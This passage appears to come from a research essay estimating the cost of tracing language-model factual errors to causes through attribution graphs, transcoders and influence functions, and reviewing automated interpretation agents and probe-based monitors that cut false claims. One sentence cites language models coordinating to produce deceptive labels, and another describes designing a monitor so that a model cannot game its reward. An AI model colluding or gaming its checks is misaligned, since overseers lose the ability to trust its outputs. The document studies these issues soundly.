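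The graph estimate is probably too high. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports about 40 minutes on one H100 for each graph of an image generator, which has far more positions to trace through than a short prompt does. The estimate of human time is better supported. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two hours for a researcher, so 10,000 graphs would take one person roughly 6 to 11 working years.

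The estimate for influence queries starts from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which stored compressed gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. This one-time step took about 68 to 72 hours on one GPU. Scoring 1,000 answers against all the examples then took between 36 and 470 seconds, depending on how much detail the compression kept. The table multiplies these figures by 166, the ratio of 365 million to 2.2 million. This may overstate the time for the one-time step, because the pretraining passages average about 440 tokens and the fine-tuning examples had up to 1,024.

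At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the influence scores would cost about $35,000, or $3.50 per claim. Most of the total is the one-time cost.

Checking the scores by retraining the model would be expensive. Training this model on two passes through its data takes about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations, or 21,000 GPU-hours. Training three models with the suspect pages and three without them would cost roughly $380,000 at the same price, and doing this for each of 10,000 claims would cost almost $4 billion. Restarting from a saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would be much cheaper but would test only one stretch of training. Retraining therefore makes sense only for a cause that many errors share.

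### Who can pay the fixed costs?

A cross-layer transcoder can be much larger than the model it imitates, because each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, open-source software for training these transcoders, and tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. A transcoder for that model with 65,536 features per layer would have about 20 billion parameters, compared with about 1 billion in the model itself.

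Training the transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. It also required a record of the model's internal activity on 300 million tokens, which compression reduced from about 20 terabytes to 4. Graphs made with the transcoder had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, similar to those from other transcoders of this type. So a university group can afford to train a transcoder for a small model.

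The budget allows 1,000 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming the same number of features per layer and a training time proportional to the transcoder's size. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, compared with about 1 million for Llama, and presumably took far more computation to train. Google has published transcoders for Gemma 2, so those models need no new training. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs from the model's own neurons, so they don't need a transcoder.

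Influence functions use training gradients, which can be stored or recalculated for each batch of questions. Li and colleagues' LoRIF paper compared the two approaches on GPT-2. Recalculating with EK-FAC took 20 hours for 487 questions. LoRIF processed the same questions in under five minutes using 511 gigabytes of stored gradients, after about six hours of preparation. Its scores predicted the results of retraining slightly less well than EK-FAC's, with a rank correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.39.

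Storing gradients is practical only with heavy compression. A single uncompressed gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 62.4 gigabytes. *LoRIF* treats each layer's gradient as a table of numbers and approximates it by multiplying one column by one row, so a table of 1,000 by 1,000 needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* keeps only the most informative directions and stores one bit for whether the gradient points forwards or backwards along each. This reduces the 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes.

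Calculating and compressing each gradient still took 0.247 seconds on a recent Nvidia chip, the B200. At that rate, processing the 3.2 billion documents in the training text of OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and 370 terabytes of storage. The curvature estimate takes less computation, since *Concept Influence* fits it on 5,000 examples by default and reuses it.

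These larger figures remain untested. Li and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter model, but only covered its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *STRIDE* (2026) reports influence scores for pretraining data, tested on 500 examples. The running time was 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. Chang and colleagues worked with 160 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions in a modern training set.

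Lack of access limits outside researchers more than lack of money does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights or training text of their leading models, so outsiders can vary the prompt but can't use a probe, build a graph or calculate an influence score. They can study the Karpathy error only by changing the prompt's wording, and only while Anthropic keeps the model available.

Outsiders can use probes and graphs on a model with open weights, but they usually don't have its training data. OLMo and Apertus (the family that includes the 70-billion-parameter model above) come with both weights and training data. An outsider could look for a similar error in one of them and trace that instead, though two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. A developer has all the access it needs to its own models, and the costs above are small compared with training a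 leading model. It is unclear whether many developers think the work is worth the staff time.

### Letting models do the reading

Human reading, especially sorting a graph's features into groups, is the largest item in the budget. Researchers have also done more to automate this step than any other.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by running the model on four or five related prompts. A feature that responds to "Texas" in every prompt goes into a "Texas" group. A feature that responds to small words such as "is" just before "Austin" goes into a group for saying "Austin". The rules are fixed, so a researcher can see why each feature is in its group.

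For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while people had sorted 21 into five. To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the groups for one state, strengthened those for another, and checked whether Gemma 2 2B named the second state's capital. In tests with Dallas as the target, this worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Changing the same number of random features never worked.

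The results on other kinds of question were mixed:

| Answer to be changed | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capital | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book, from a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company, from a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter, from a painting | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

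These figures count the best result for each pair of answers, after trying up to seven combinations of groups and several strengths. The test with random features used three attempts, each with a similar search over strengths. The unequal number of attempts can't explain such a large difference, but a single change chosen in advance would succeed less often than these figures suggest.

Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features and asked it to group them, which cost 5 to 60 cents per graph. To compare these groups with human ones, they gave a model each group's description and asked it to pick out the texts that activate the group. For groups of similar size, it was right 81.7% of the time with automatic groups and 81.8% with human ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found the intermediate step, such as Texas. Strengthening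 that step made the correct answer more likely even when the model being studied had originally answered wrongly. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how that model calculates.

Arora and colleagues report similar quality for graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model use each description to predict which input words activate a group of neurons and which output words the group promotes. For input words, the average correlation between predictions and true values was 0.77 with automatic descriptions and 0.78 with human ones. For output words, it was 0.81 with automatic descriptions and 0.65 with human ones.

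All this reduces the work of reading graphs, but it doesn't make them more faithful to the model. The tests also mostly use questions whose mechanism researchers already understand, whereas for an unexplained error they have no known mechanism to check the results against. Patel and colleagues came closer to testing that case when they produced 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were. The researchers examined only ten of them and found two that seemed informative.

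AI agents can go further by running experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them, and reports that this improves on labels written in one attempt. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons, and a model given those descriptions could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

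Automatic scores need some human checking too. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a single score can hide quite different failures and cites work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

Other agents look for the causes of errors without examining the model's internals. *AgentRx* (2026) searches the log of a failed multi-step task for the first serious mistake that the system did not recover from, and assigns it to one of nine categories. It located that step 75% better on average than earlier methods. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups failures by their apparent cause and creates new tasks to see whether the same failure returns. The diagnoses that both papers call causes are descriptions of behaviour. From "ignored an instruction", for example, a developer would learn what to fix but not why the model ignored it.

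*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that can use probes, autoencoders and circuit-finding methods as tools. Such an agent might be able to take a false claim and look for its causes in the prompt, the model's internal steps and the training data. None of the studies described here has done this for a large set of factual errors.

### Reducing errors without explaining them

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduced a model's invented claims without tracing any of them to their causes. The model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the factual claims in these answers and used web search to judge whether each was true. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in the text and another to predict which were false.

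When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce ones that score higher. The scoring probes read the original model's activity, which training leaves unchanged, so the model can't raise its score simply by altering the activity that the probes read.

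The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This total has three parts:

- The trained model made 10% fewer false claims even without the monitor.
- Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed another 35 percentage points.
- The retractions and corrections themselves contributed 13.

So most of the improvement depends on running the monitor while the model writes. Adding the monitor to the original model, without extra training, already gave a reduction of roughly 31%.

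Scoring with probes was also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing scores for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. They still needed Gemini's labels to train the probes.

After training, the model made 63.4 claims per answer without the monitor, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Most benchmark results barely changed, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The evaluation calls for some caution because Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final answers. The researchers checked many labels by hand, but any consistent mistakes Gemini makes could affect both.

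A developer who wants fewer false claims in the answers people read may need only a fix that works on new questions and preserves correct answers, even if the causes of the errors remain unknown. Many medical treatments worked before anyone understood why. The fix here was tested on what the developer cares about, and explaining each error would have taken much more work.

The case for finding causes is stronger for the errors that remain. The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly. The missed claims may well include the associated errors that resemble correct memories when probed, although Prasad and colleagues did not test this. More monitoring of the same kind would not help much with those associated errors.

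Finding a cause also matters if the cause will outlast the fix. Suppose a batch of mislabelled documents teaches a model a false fact about a medicine. A monitor might catch the claim in this model, but the developer's next model would learn it from the same documents. Someone deciding whether to correct a database, or investigating whether an attacker planted the documents, needs to know where the claim came from. And if a fix later stops working, a developer who never knew why it worked will have a harder time repairing it.

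### Sort, sample, trace and repair

A developer could apply the less resource-intensive methods to every error and the more intensive ones to a sample. Researchers have demonstrated most of the parts separately, but combining them into one procedure is still a proposal.

The first step would be to sort all 10,000 errors. Tong and colleagues' reruns and knowledge test could do most of the sorting, with help from Brink and colleagues' probe for the source of an answer. Researchers have demonstrated both on benchmarks, but the resulting groups would be only a starting point for finding root causes.

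The developer would then trace a random sample, including errors from every group. Suppose that 300 traces found the same cause in 60 cases, or 20%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{300}}\approx0.045$$

so this cause probably accounts for between 1,550 and 2,450 of the 10,000 errors. A cause that never appeared in the sample would probably account for fewer than 100. Reading 300 graphs by hand would take 300 to 600 hours, which is two to four months' work for one person and much more realistic than 10,000 graphs.

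This calculation assumes that every trace succeeds. If only about a quarter produce a satisfying explanation, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for their graphs, 300 attempts would yield 75 explanations, and the margin of error would grow from 4.5 to about 9 percentage points. Worse, the errors that are easy to explain may differ from the others, and no formula corrects for that bias. The developer should therefore report unexplained errors as a separate category.

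The last step is to repair the suspected cause and see which errors disappear. Before the repair, the developer would set aside errors that nobody had traced and predict which of them share that cause. If the explanation is right, the repair should fix many of the errors predicted to share the cause and few of the others, and it should make few correct answers wrong.

Suppose a repair is tested on 1,000 untraced errors with the suspected cause, 1,000 other errors and 1,000 correct answers. If it fixed 600 of the first group and 50 of the second, and spoiled 20 correct answers, that would be good evidence for the explanation. If it fixed 300 errors in each of the first two groups and spoiled 150 correct answers, it probably just made the model more cautious, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they amplified the components for abstaining.

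Researchers have already used repairs as tests on a smaller scale. Ladhak and colleagues retrained their news summariser without the suspect examples. Mazur and colleagues used attribution graphs to correct an image generator's tendency to give objects their usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph fixed the colour more often than changing only the starting feature, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. Human annotators judged the images without knowing which method had produced each one.

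Neither study started with a large random sample of errors, and the second is about pictures rather than false claims. For language models, someone would still have to show that finding the cause of a few factual errors makes it possible to predict which of many other errors a repair will fix.

The Karpathy explanation would be a good candidate for such a test. A developer could fine-tune a model, using examples that don't mention Karpathy, to answer questions about a researcher's papers only when it can reliably recall one. If familiar names stop the model from declining, this training should reduce invented answers about other well-known researchers much more than it reduces arithmetic errors, and the model should still name the papers it knows. The developer would also need to check that a familiar name alone no longer suppressed the "can't answer" features, because the training could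 have reduced the errors in some other way.
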